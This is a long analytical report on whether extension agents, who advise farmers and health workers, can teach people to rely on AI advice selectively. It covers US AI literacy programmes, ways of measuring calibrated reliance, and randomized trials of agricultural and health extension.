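# What the Evidence on Extension Agents Implies for AI Literacy and Calibrated Reliance

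## Extension agents and the case for using them to teach AI

An extension agent is a trained worker who gives farmers technical advice, such as which seed to plant, how much fertilizer to spread, or what is eating the maize. The name comes from extending the knowledge of universities and research stations to people who will never study there. Agents may work for a ministry of agriculture, a public university, a company, a cooperative or a charity. Governments and development organisations now want them to use AI tools to answer farmers' questions and to teach people to use such tools themselves. Agents are an attractive choice because they have spent decades introducing unfamiliar technology to people with good reasons to be careful. It is harder to say whether they have also taught people when not to use it, but a large body of research on agricultural and health workers is relevant to that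 question.

The International Food Policy Research Institute's *Agricultural Extension*, which draws on interviews with 71 frontline workers in Malawi in 2016 and 2017, describes a heavy workload that often includes tasks other than extension. As well as traveling to farms and collecting data, agents help distribute inputs and write reports. Any new duty, including teaching AI, would have to fit alongside this work.

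Community health workers, including Nigeria's community health extension workers, do comparable work in medicine. They have less training than nurses or doctors and give basic care and advice where people live. In many countries they test feverish children for malaria, treat diarrhoea and send serious cases to a clinic. Their experience is useful for thinking about AI because a diagnostic test gives a definite answer that the worker and the patient can follow or ignore, and researchers can often find out afterwards whether they should have followed it.

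Very little advice goes directly from scientists to farmers. Researchers brief specialists, specialists train agents, and agents often train lead farmers, who are chosen to learn from an agent and teach their neighbours. The people who pass on the advice form a transmission chain. In the training-and-visit system, which the World Bank promoted from the 1970s, specialists drilled agents in a few messages every fortnight, and the agents took these messages to selected "contact farmers". Suppose a research station finds that a new bean outyields the old one if farmers sow it early and on well-drained soil. This finding, with its two conditions, may pass through four people before it reaches a lead farmer's neighbour.

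Extension services use such chains largely because they have so few agents. Most countries have one for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* In Uganda, the Monitor newspaper reported one agent per 1,800 farmers, against a recommended one per 500. Nigeria has a much worse shortage, although estimates vary. Trust Radio's *1 extension worker for 6,466 farmers worrisome* cites a figure from a national review meeting in 2025, while the broadcaster AIT (2026) reported one agent per 10,000 farmers, ten times the load that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization recommends. The estimates may differ partly because the lower one counts farm families rather than individual farmers. Even at the lower estimate, an agent who visited three families on each of 250 working days a year would need more than eight years to see every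 family once.

This shortage is the usual argument for AI advice. The World Bank describes tools that answer by voice in the farmer's language and diagnose crop diseases from photographs, including FarmerChat, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green. It estimates that combining such tools with human advisers could cut the yearly cost of extension from about $5 per farmer to under $1. Under that plan, agents would remain, but each would serve more farmers and have an AI tool to consult.

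### How researchers tell whether agents make a difference

Farmers who meet an agent often differ from farmers who do not. They may own more land, live nearer the road or be keener, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure the agent's effect. In a randomized trial, researchers use a lottery to decide which villages, agents or farmers get a service. If the lottery covers enough of them, the groups are otherwise alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, and any later difference between them is due to the service, apart from chance variation. A quasi-experimental study has no lottery and instead relies on circumstances that created similar groups to compare, such as a programme that reached some districts years before others. Suppose adoption of a new seed (the share of farmers using it) rises from 10 to 30 percent in districts with the programme and from 10 to 18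 percent in districts still waiting for it. The programme's estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 12 percentage points. That estimate is right only if adoption would have changed by the same amount in both sets of districts without the programme, which earlier data can make plausible but cannot prove. Both designs estimate an average effect for the place and people studied. A 12-point rise in adoption does not show whether the seed suited the farmers who adopted it, unless the researchers also measured who stood to gain from it.

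### What AI-Ready America means by AI literacy

The most explicit plan to use extension to teach AI is American. In March 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched AI-Ready America with the Department of Labor, the Small Business Administration and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), the part of the Department of Agriculture that supports extension. Its call for proposals, *TechAccess* (2026), offers $1 million a year for three years, with a possible fourth, to each of up to 56 "Coordination Hubs", one for each state, territory and the District of Columbia. NSF is choosing the hubs in three rounds, and letters of intent for the second are due on December 15, 2026. A separate award of up to $5 million a year will fund a national body to coordinate them.

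AI literacy, in ordinary terms, is the knowledge and skill a person needs to use AI tools and judge their output. NSF treats it as part of being "AI-Ready", which means being somewhere on a continuum of literacy (understanding AI), proficiency (applying it) and fluency (creating with it). Literacy starts with understanding two questions, "Why AI?" and "When AI?", which NSF doesn't elaborate on.

For more detail it refers the hubs to national guidance such as the AI Literacy Framework, a voluntary resource that the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued in February. The framework defines AI literacy as a set of basic competencies that "enable individuals to use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly", with most attention to generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request (quoted in THE Journal's *Department of Labor Report Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy*, 2026). JD Supra's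 *U.S. Department of Labor Issues AI Literacy Framework* summarises the first of five skill areas as covering how AI works and what its limitations are, including the risk of inaccurate answers.

The two definitions fit together reasonably well, but NSF's question "When AI?" is ambiguous. A farmer can apply it to kinds of task, and perhaps decide to use the chatbot for drafting a loan application but not for choosing a pesticide dose. The farmer can also apply it to a single answer, such as the dose recommended for one field, and decide whether to act on it. The Labor Department's word "evaluate" covers the second decision more clearly than NSF's question does. Both decisions are part of calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right for the case and not otherwise.

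### What the programme asks of Cooperative Extension

Cooperative Extension is the American extension system. Its agents work for land-grant universities, which are public institutions with a legal duty to serve their states, and federal, state and county governments share the cost. SeedAI's *AI-Ready America* points out that the system has had people in nearly every US county for more than a century. SeedAI is a Washington non-profit, and its report, which has the same name as the programme, came out of a January 2026 workshop of about 100 experts. NSF helped pay for the workshop and lists the report among the programme's background material, but the report's opinions are not NSF's.

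NSF mostly wants Extension to help with AI adoption. In its call, NSF tells the hubs to offer local governments, small businesses and others practical assistance with AI, from advice and training to installing and customising the software. The hubs should do this through organisations that already give hands-on local support, and Cooperative Extension is the first example listed, ahead of job centres and small-business advisers. NSF also names Extension among the "technology adoption" organisations that applicants should consider as partners, and gives NIFA the task of connecting the hubs to it. Under a separate heading on training, the hubs coordinate existing courses and do not normally teach, and NSF does not mention Extension. SeedAI's workshop report goes further and recommends that the Department of Agriculture and NSF jointly pay to train county agents in AI so that the agents can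 teach it.

Agents will not receive an approved tool to teach, either. In slides for an April webinar, NSF (2026) said that the programme does not recommend specific AI tools or models and that hubs should find ones that suit their state. Someone at the hubs, or working under them, will therefore have to learn where each tool fails.

NSF measures the hubs' success mostly by counts. Each hub must report how many people it trained, how many businesses and public bodies it assisted, and how many hours or dollars they saved by adopting AI, along with tallies of meetings and technical assistance. Hubs may add their own measures, but the required ones would not distinguish a trainee who has learned to catch a chatbot's mistakes from one who has learned to use it more often.

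### What extension staff told the Extension Foundation

The Extension Foundation, which builds shared technology for Cooperative Extension, has asked people who work in Extension about AI. Its *2026 Extension Foundation National AI Report* (Weibe, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey from the summer of 2025, several rounds of discussion with directors and administrators, and sessions with frontline staff at a February 2026 conference in Savannah, Georgia.

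The survey went to all 112 land-grant universities and drew 47 responses, most of them from deans, directors and other leaders. Seventy-three percent of respondents described their institution's leadership as enthusiastic or cautiously optimistic about AI. But 52 percent were unsure of the direction of their institution's AI policies, 53 percent did not know whether current policies dealt adequately with AI's risks, and 36 percent were unsure whether AI tools would cut workload. With so few responses, two or three different answers would shift any of these figures by several points, and the figures mostly reflect the views of leaders.

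Frontline staff were warier. In Savannah, they described vague guidance and warnings about risk without instructions for managing it. Many saw AI as another duty on top of a full workload. Leaders expected efficiency, but staff described what Weibe and colleagues call a "productivity paradox", in which the time AI saves in producing material goes into checking it. Some worried that their work would shift from creating knowledge to verifying what AI produces. Some also objected on principle, because Extension teaches people to conserve water and energy, and AI uses a good deal of both.

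Staff believed that people's trust depends on the educator's openness, rigour and accountability, not on any quality of the AI system. They saw themselves as guardians who keep biased or incorrect information from the public and help people recognise it. In the earlier discussions, leaders had put training first. Staff were largely teaching themselves, and the leaders wanted a national programme with several levels, certificates of competence and instruction in checking data.

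The Savannah findings are themes from group activities. The report does not give the number of staff who took part or how many held each view, so the findings show which worries exist in the workforce but not how common they are. The report also presents ExtensionBot, a chatbot that answers from Extension's own publications, as a response to the burden of checking. The Foundation makes ExtensionBot, so it has a stake in that remedy.

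### The argument in six premises

These documents suggest an argument that none of them sets out in full. Its conclusion is that if governments pay extension agents to learn AI and teach it, the public will become better at knowing when to rely on AI. The reconstruction below supplies the steps this conclusion needs, including some that the programmes' designers may never have considered, and notes which claims appear in their documents.

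1. Agents change what people do. If they did not, training them would improve nobody's habits but their own. SeedAI asserts this outright: teachers, nurses, business advisers and other intermediaries shape how everyone else engages with technology and act as "multipliers of impact and trust". Its report cites a COVID-19 campaign in which nearly $10 million went through 72 land-grant universities to promote vaccination and reached twenty million people. That is a count of people reached, not of people vaccinated.

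2. Agents change behaviour selectively, so that use of a technology rises where it helps and falls where it does not. An agent who raised use everywhere would spread AI without spreading AI literacy. "When AI?" expresses the aim. SeedAI's report comes closer to a claim about Extension itself, which it describes as naturally starting from a community's needs and not from the technology, and it recommends training facilitators to define a local problem before they ask whether AI is an appropriate answer. It does not go as far as claiming that agents have reduced the use of earlier technologies where those did no good.

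3. People trust agents about as much as the agents deserve. Too little trust and good advice goes to waste; too much, and an agent's mistakes about AI become the farmer's. The documents are emphatic that people do trust Extension, and SeedAI gives reasons, chiefly the agents' long local presence and their independence from companies with something to sell. Those are reasons to think agents honest. How often their advice is correct, and whether trust keeps pace with that, the documents leave aside.

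4. Stated limits survive the transmission chain, and people act on them. Stated limits are what users hear about where a technology fails, how often and for whom. The Labor Department's framework puts limitations in the curriculum, and SeedAI wants a national system for training the trainers, which would make the chain longer. What a farmer at the far end would still hear about those limits, or do about them, is not something either document takes up.

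5. Agents with AI training judge AI's advice well themselves. SeedAI reports that agents generally pick up AI tools ad hoc, without support or recognised credentials, and argues that they need training before they can help others. Weibe and colleagues want that training to include critical evaluation of AI output. Both take it that training is the remedy. Neither measured how well agents can tell a good AI answer from a bad one, before training or after it.

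6. AI is enough like earlier technologies for the evidence about them to carry over. Almost everything known about extension agents concerns seed, fertilizer, medical tests and the like, so the whole argument leans on this step. SeedAI states it plainly: the United States has built systems for spreading earlier technologies "with great success", and many of their lessons "can and should be directly applied" to AI. The same report also records a worry that pulls the other way. Participants in the workshop warned that AI changes faster than anyone can revise a course about it, so that students may be learning about tools that are already out of date.

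## What calibrated reliance means and how it is measured

Calibrated reliance, which AI researchers usually call appropriate reliance, means following advice when it is likely to be right and not otherwise. It is a pattern over many decisions, so a single decision is little evidence of it. For example, a farmer who ignores a chatbot's wrong pesticide dose may have spotted the mistake, or may ignore all of the chatbot's advice.

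Calibrated reliance is easy to confuse with trust, which is an attitude. A farmer can trust an extension agent and still think the agent is wrong about one field, or distrust a seed dealer and buy the seed anyway because no other shop is open. Scores on trust questionnaires predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores followed an AI system's recommendations more often, but the scores accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often they did so. Calibrated reliance also differs from adoption, which is a count of the people who have taken something up, whether or not it suits them, and from accuracy, which is a property of the tool. A chatbot that gives the right answer nine times in ten has the same accuracy whoever uses it, but a user may still act on a wrong answer and reject several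 right ones.

### Misuse and disuse

The idea comes from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways of getting reliance wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, often because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one field in 1,000 has a certain pest, and an alarm detects every infestation but also goes off in 5 percent of healthy fields. About 50 false alarms will then sound for each true one, and a farmer could reasonably stop checking them.

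*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See attributed such failures partly to trust that does not match what the automation can do, and they distinguished three aspects of this match. Calibration is the overall match between trust and capability. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions at particular times or the system as a whole. A farmer whose trust is specific might rely on a chatbot for planting dates but not for pesticide doses, and might reconsider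 after an update.

People who are trusting by nature do not necessarily misuse automation. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53 percent of its failures, while low scorers caught 19 percent.

### Discrimination

The simplest measure of selective reliance is discrimination, the share of good advice a person follows minus the share of bad advice the person follows:

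Discrimination = P(follow | good advice) − P(follow | bad advice)

P(follow | good advice) is the probability that the person follows a piece of advice, given that it is good. Someone who follows all the good advice and none of the bad scores 1, while someone who follows all or none of the advice scores 0.

Suppose an AI tool looks at photographs of rashes and advises a community health worker whether to send each patient to a clinic. Of 100 pieces of advice, 70 are right. The worker follows 60, of which 42 are right.

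| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Not followed | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

This worker followed 60 percent of the right advice (42 of 70 pieces) and 60 percent of the wrong advice (18 of 30), so discrimination is zero. Although turning down 40 pieces of advice looks selective, the worker's choices were no better than a random draw, because 70 percent of the advice followed was right, the same share as in all the advice.

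That apparent caution leads to fewer right decisions. Each question has only two answers, so rejecting advice produces a right decision exactly when the advice is wrong. The worker therefore gets 42 + 12 = 54 cases right, against 70 for someone who always follows the tool. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues give the general formula in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023; journal version 2025) and use it to separate how much people rely on advice from how well they do so. A worker who follows 60 of these 100 pieces of advice could make between 30 and 90 right decisions, depending on which 60. A worker who follows fewer than 40 would make fewer right decisions than the tool alone, even with perfect selection.

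### What experiments measure

People often reach the same answer as the AI on their own, so their final answer doesn't show whether they relied on its advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by recording people's answers before and after they see the advice. Its 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their answer. The study's two measures count only cases where the first answer differed from the AI's. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

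Participants who saw only the verdict switched to right advice in 30 percent of cases and resisted wrong advice in 72 percent, which means they followed wrong advice in 28 percent. They mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. Under the discrimination formula, the small difference between 30 and 28 percent suggests that they could not reliably recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72 percent as a sign that they could.

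Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. They followed 39 percent of the right advice and 31 percent of the wrong, so their discrimination was about eight points, compared with under two in the first group. Each of these percentages has a standard error of about three points, so the improvement could easily be chance. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups, 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, even though the second group was nine points more likely to switch to right advice.

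A single combined score for appropriate reliance can improve even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved the overall score. People who saw them followed 74.6 percent of correct advice, compared with 69.9 percent without explanations, but they overrode wrong advice no more often (37.7 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent). According to the paper, the better score is not evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

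Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object more basically to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following the AI when it is correct and not when it is incorrect. They argue that this definition judges people by something they could not know when they decided. It also combines the difficulty of knowing how often the AI is right with that of knowing which cases it is right about, and it counts a mistake on a case where either choice was almost equally likely to be right the same as a mistake on an obvious one.

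Their alternative compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows exactly what it implies. Return to the health worker, and suppose that the 100 cases are ones in which the worker's own first opinion differed from the tool's. Sixty of the photographs are clear, and the tool is right about 54 of them. Forty are blurred, and it is right about only 16. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool on every clear photograph and on no blurred one, and gets 54 + 24 = 78 cases right. Guo and colleagues divide the gap between 78 and the worker's 54 into two parts:

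- Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too rarely. To find it, they ask how well an ideal decision-maker would do if obliged to follow the tool exactly as often as the worker did. Here the ideal number is 60, which is the number the worker followed, so the reliance loss is zero.
- Discrimination loss comes from following the tool in the wrong cases. Here it is the whole gap of 24 right decisions.

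(Guo and colleagues then divide both losses by the most that combining the person and the tool could add. In this case that is 78 − 70 = 8.)

The ideal decision-maker's discrimination is 57 points rather than 100 because the tool gets six of the clear photographs wrong and nothing in those photographs shows that it will. A low score is therefore not always the user's fault, since the information needed for a better one sometimes does not exist.

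Guo and colleagues found much the same imbalance in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, and the original researchers suspected that this was why explanations had not helped. But correcting how often participants followed the AI would have improved their performance very little, because most of the loss came from accepting its answers to the wrong questions.

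The difference matters when designing an AI course. Telling health workers that the tool is right 70 percent of the time may change how often they follow it, while telling them that it fails on blurred photographs helps them decide when to follow it. These two effects are not fully separate, though. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who learned the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of influential words.

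Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it by behaviour and found the measures still fragmented. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so these experiments provide little evidence about agents or farmers who know their crops well.

### Why adoption rates cannot show calibration

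Trials of extension usually report adoption, which does not show whether the farmers who adopted a technology are the ones it suits. Suppose that a new seed would benefit 40 farmers in a village of 100, and that 40 farmers plant it. The adoption rate is 40 percent whoever they are. Discrimination is 1 if they are exactly the 40 who would benefit, and zero if they are 16 of those 40 and 24 of the other 60. They could even all be farmers whom the seed does not suit. When a technology suits nearly everyone, adoption is a fair guide to benefit, but the trial cannot show whether people would reject bad advice, because they receive hardly any.

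The best-known evidence that farmers differ in this way concerns hybrid maize in Kenya. Hybrid seed greatly raises average farm profits, yet many farmers do not plant it, and researchers had often looked for an obstacle such as a lack of information or credit. *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri 2009, published in *Econometrica* in 2011) proposed a simpler explanation, that benefits and costs vary widely among farmers. Suri estimated a model of yields in which the return to hybrid seed differs by farmer and may partly determine who plants it.

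The farmers with the highest estimated gross returns to hybrid seed did not use it, and poor infrastructure made it costly for them to get. Another group had lower returns and did use it. Farmers at the margin had returns of about zero and started and stopped using it from season to season. Suri concluded that these decisions looked rational given the costs.

Suppose hybrid seed would add 3,000 shillings to the value of a farmer's harvest but cost 3,500 to buy and bring home. The farmer is right to refuse it. An agent who persuades the farmer to buy it anyway will improve the programme's adoption figures and make the farmer 500 shillings poorer. A nearby seed shop would do more good, because it would make the seed cheaper to bring home. If the gain only equalled the cost, adoption would still raise the programme's figures but leave the farmer no better or worse off.

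Suri's result shows that differences in net benefit explain the pattern of choices well, but it does not prove that each farmer worked out the costs correctly. Bird (2020), in *Filling a niche*, notes that a large majority of Kenyan farmers had adopted hybrids by the early 1990s, and points to the supply of suitable varieties as a complementary reason for low adoption elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Where suitable varieties are lacking, not adopting can also be correct, since a farmer gains nothing from a variety bred for somewhere else.

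### Outcomes that do bear on calibration

Some studies of extension and health workers measure outcomes that say more than adoption does.

One sign of calibrated reliance is that people who were using too much of something use less. If half the farmers in a district spread too much fertilizer and half too little, those who follow good advice should cut back in the first group and add more in the second. The district's average might not change. A cut among the heavy users is informative because an agent who simply promotes fertilizer would not produce it. The evidence is stronger if the light users don't cut back too, since farmers who had lost faith in fertilizer would all use less.

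Another measure is how health workers respond to a negative malaria test. When a feverish patient tests negative, the result amounts to advice against giving a drug that the patient may have come for. Treatment after a positive result shows little about reliance on the test, because the worker might have given the drug anyway. Schemmer and colleagues count only disagreements for the same reason. The useful figure is how many patients get the drug after a negative result, and a high number is harder to defend when the test is more accurate.

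The last measure is whether farmers' responses vary with the forecast. Forecasts predict good rains in some years and poor rains in others, so researchers can check whether farmers invest more after a good forecast and less after a bad one. If farmers invest more whatever the forecast predicts, they are responding to the attention rather than the information. Calibrated farmers would also respond more strongly where forecasts have been more accurate.

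None of these outcomes measures discrimination, which can be calculated only if someone marks each piece of advice as right or wrong and recipients get some of both. Most extension trials promote one recommendation that the researchers already believe in. AI tools make mistakes on their own, so trials of AI advice, such as a Nigerian trial of AI second opinions for health workers, are better suited to measuring discrimination.

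### Judging the adviser but not the advice

Many farmers cannot tell whether a particular recommendation is sound, but they may still know whom to ask. Suppose an agent's advice is right 90 times in 100, and a farmer who cannot spot the ten errors follows all of it. The farmer's discrimination is zero, the same as the health worker's, but it would be odd to call the farmer's reliance badly calibrated, because each piece of advice was likely to be right.

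The definition gives the sensible answer here, provided that "likely" means likely given what the user can know. Schemmer and colleagues accept the same point for errors that nobody can detect, where a person should always follow the AI if it does better on average and never if it does worse. Zero discrimination can therefore mean either that the user ignored a useful cue, as the health worker did with the clear and blurred photographs, or that the user had no cue, as with the farmer.

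The farmer's skill becomes visible when there is more than one adviser. Suppose a pesticide seller also gives the farmer 100 pieces of advice, only 40 of them right, and the farmer ignores them all. Across both advisers, the farmer has followed 69 percent of the good advice (90 of 130 pieces) and 14 percent of the bad (10 of 70). Discrimination is now 55 percentage points, but it is still zero for each adviser alone, so researchers who study one adviser at a time would miss the farmer's skill.

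This kind of reliance is only as good as the farmer's grounds for judging the adviser. Lee and See list three: how well the adviser has performed, how the adviser works, and what the adviser is for, which for a human adviser includes any motive to lie. An agent's independence from sellers is evidence only about motive. Past performance is better evidence that the advice is correct, as long as the task stays the same. After twenty years of sound advice about maize, a farmer has good reason to trust the agent's next recommendation on maize, but much less reason to trust that the agent can tell when a chatbot is wrong.

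## How far extension agents change what people do

A farmer may have good reason to trust an agent's advice on maize and still not act on it. Results from randomized trials are mixed on how often advice leads to action. Agents and the farmers they train can change what other people do, sometimes by a lot, but often only the people trained to pass on the advice change what they do.

### When the lesson stops with the lead farmer

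*Seeing is believing?* (Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu, 2017) studied the last step of the transmission chain, from contact farmers to their neighbours, in Mozambique. Every village had contact farmers, who do the job of lead farmers, and access to the same extension network. In some villages, the researchers trained the contact farmers directly instead of leaving the training to extension agents. Those contact farmers took up the new technology, but their neighbours largely did not. A programme that counted people trained, as NSF's hubs must, would have recorded this as a success.

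Malawi has used lead farmers nationwide since 2009, with similar results. *Modeling the Effectiveness of the Lead Farmer Approach in Agricultural Extension Service* (Ragasa 2019) linked 531 lead farmers to surveys of 2,800 farming households. Only 13 percent of farmers had received advice from a lead farmer in the previous two years. Contact with one had no detectable effect on whether farmers knew of the main recommended practices or used them. The study surveyed the same households repeatedly but was not a randomized trial, so other differences between farmers could still have affected the result.

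Some lead farmers did make a difference, which the average does not show. Awareness and adoption were higher where lead farmers used the practices themselves and had regular training. Lead farmers did little where no strong agent or community leader worked with them, so Ragasa concluded that they add to agents' work but do not replace it.

### A trial of messengers and rewards

A large trial, also in Malawi, tested whether a different messenger or a small reward would help. BenYishay and Mobarak (2014), in *Social Learning and Communication*, randomly assigned 168 villages to a control group or to one of three kinds of messenger promoting a new way of growing maize. According to J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, an extension agent promoted it in 25 villages, a lead farmer in 50, and a group of five "peer farmers" in 45, with the other 48 villages as controls. Villagers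 regarded the lead farmers, who were literate early adopters, as leaders and the peer farmers as ordinary people.

The agents took a three-day course on either pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold moisture, or Chinese composting, which turns crop residues into fertilizer. In the lead-farmer and peer-farmer villages, the agents then trained those farmers, who were supposed to teach everyone else.

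Half the messengers of each kind could also earn a reward. In the first year they earned it if villagers' average score on a test about the method rose by 20 percentage points, and in the second if adoption rose by 20 percentage points. The reward was a bicycle for agents, a large bag of fertilizer for lead farmers, and a package of legume seeds for each peer farmer. Rewards cost at most about $80 per village.

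Without rewards, very little happened. After two years, pit planting was 2.2 percentage points more common in the agents' villages than in control villages, and lead farmers and peer farmers had no detectable effect. Composting did not increase under any of the three. With rewards, adoption rose much more, although the working paper and J-PAL's summary of the trial give different figures:

| Rewarded messenger | Pit planting: working paper | Pit planting: J-PAL | Composting: working paper | Composting: J-PAL |
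|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension agent | +5.5 | no increase | +19.0 | +12.6 |
| Lead farmer | +6.3 | +7 | +14.4 | +27.5 |
| Five peer farmers | +10.2 | +14 | +26.1 | +39.1 |

(All figures are percentage points above the control villages, where about 1 percent of farmers used pit planting.)

In both sources, rewarded peer farmers performed best by a wide margin. The sources differ on whether agents or lead farmers did better at promoting composting, so the trial is weak evidence on that point.

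The trial measures the effect of training an agent in something new and asking the agent to pass it on, which is closer to what the AI programmes propose than simply having an agent. It doesn't measure what agents achieve compared with having none, because the control villages also had agents, who carried on with their usual work.

In villages where unrewarded agents worked alone, people scored 18 to 20 points higher on the test after the first year than people in the control group, who averaged only 9 percent. This was the largest knowledge gain in the trial, larger even than with rewarded agents, which surprised BenYishay and Mobarak. Yet it led to almost no adoption a year later. An AI course that tests people only at the end could find a similar gain and miss that they don't go on to use what they learned.

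### What makes a messenger effective

The reward first changed what the peer farmers themselves learned and did. Trained peer farmers who were not offered a reward knew hardly more about the method than untrained peer farmers picked by other villages. Those who were offered one scored about twice as high as their untrained counterparts. The reward also more than doubled the share of villagers who reported that peer farmers had held a demonstration or training session, to 75 percent.

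Villagers rated rewarded peer farmers as more honest and more knowledgeable than unrewarded ones. But the peer farmers earned nothing from selling seed or fertilizer, so this finding gives little reassurance about dealers who earn commission.

Resemblance to the audience also seems to matter. Villagers rated lead farmers higher than peer farmers for trustworthiness and farming skill, and talked to them more often, but peer farmers had the advantage of farming under more familiar conditions. Forty-three percent of villagers thought the average peer farmer's land was similar in size to their own, compared with 34 percent for lead farmers. Among rewarded peer farmers, those whose farms were most like their neighbours' were the most persuasive. The published article, *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2019), reports that belonging to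 the same group, such as a church, also helped.

Farmers are sensible to give more weight to advice from people who face the same costs. A wealthy farmer with an ox-cart can honestly report that composting is profitable, but a neighbour who would have to rent a cart learns little from that.

The evidence that resemblance matters is weaker than the evidence that rewards matter, because the lottery did not vary how closely peer farmers resembled their neighbours. Peer-farmer villages also had five messengers instead of one. To account for this, BenYishay and Mobarak compared villages with similar numbers of messengers per household, and adoption was still 23 percentage points higher with rewarded peer farmers than with rewarded lead farmers.

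Personal experience with the technology is the hardest of these influences to isolate. Rewarded peer farmers were more likely to use the new method on their own land, and their neighbours were more likely to adopt it when the peer farmers did. But the reward also made peer farmers teach more, and BenYishay and Mobarak accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of teaching from that of the peer farmers' own use. Ragasa's national data also link lead farmers' own adoption to adoption by other farmers. In Mozambique, however, few neighbours adopted the technology even though contact farmers had.

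For AI, these results favour choosing agents and local volunteers who use the tools in their own work, and rewarding them for what their pupils learn. The content of the test would matter a great deal. Villagers in Malawi were scored on how deep to dig a pit, how many seeds to put in it and how much manure to add, but not on where pit planting is a bad idea. Rewarding agents and volunteers on a similar test for AI would encourage them to teach people how to use a chatbot, but not when to ignore it.

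### From changed habits to better results

In Malawi, pit planting clearly raised harvests, but another method spread further. In the pit-planting districts, maize yields were 298 kilograms per hectare higher in villages with rewarded peer farmers, or 179 kilograms (10.7 percent of the average starting yield) after adjusting for differences in yields before the trial. Only about one farmer in ten had adopted the method, so the adjusted figure implies that adopters more than doubled their yields. Earlier studies had found gains of 50 to 100 percent, and the new estimate is too imprecise to rule those out.

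Composting spread to more than twice as many farmers, but the estimated gain of 66 kilograms per hectare could easily be due to chance. The adoption figures alone would make composting look like the greater success.

The evidence of benefit is clearer for health workers. *Reducing Child Mortality in the Last Mile* (Björkman Nyqvist et al., 2019) reports a randomized trial of community health promoters in 214 Ugandan villages. The promoters were local people who visited homes, gave health advice, referred sick children to clinics, and earned money by selling medicines and other health products. After three years, deaths among children under five were 27 percent lower in villages with promoters than in those without. The programme cost about $68 for each year of life saved. The trial cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of having medicine for sale nearby, but it shows that lightly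 trained workers can have a large effect on child survival, which matters more than adoption.

### Advice sent straight to the phone

A phone service reaches farmers without a lead farmer, and often without an agent. *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2020) tested a service that gave cotton farmers in Gujarat, India, weekly voice messages and a free hotline where they could record questions for agronomists. The trial split 1,200 households into three equal groups. One received the service, another received the service and a yearly in-person session, and the third received neither.

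Over two years, almost 90 percent of farmers with access to the service called the hotline, 40 percent asked a question, and the average user spent nearly seven hours on the service. Trust in phone advice rose from about zero to more than six on a ten-point scale, and farmers relied less on input dealers for pesticide advice.

The effect on farming was smaller. An index of recommended inputs for cotton rose by 0.13 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a farmer from the middle of the control group to the 55th percentile. The increase was no longer statistically significant at the usual thresholds once Cole and Fernando adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. They found no consistent gain in yields or profits, though they note that their trial was probably too small to detect one.

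A much larger trial followed in the Indian state of Odisha. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) studied Ama Krushi, a free voice service for rice farmers that the non-profit Precision Development built with the state government. They recruited 13,675 farmers and offered the service to a random half. They measured everyone's yields by satellite, but the survey results come from only the first 5,204 farmers.

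Farmers with access to the service knew more, by 0.11 standard deviations, and followed more of its recommendations. The effects on practices ranged from 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the year and the index, and the smallest could be due to chance. Over two seasons, yields rose by 1.7 percent and the total harvest by 4.1 percent. In the second year, 21 percent of farmers without the service lost more than half their rice crop, and the service cut that risk by about a tenth.

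The benefits depended on the weather. Where heavy rain submerged fields in the first year, farmers with the service harvested 9 percent more than those without it. Where rain was scarce in the second year, they were 21 percent less likely to suffer a severe loss. The service made no difference in areas hit by sudden river flooding. It had no advance information about the flood, and farmers may not have been able to do much anyway.

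Satellite estimates agreed with the survey in the first year but showed no gain in the second. Cole and colleagues suspect that some farmers had changed which part of the plot they planted, making the plot boundaries from the start of the study out of date. Two of the four researchers work for Precision Development and a third sits on its board, which makes the second-year disagreement harder to dismiss.

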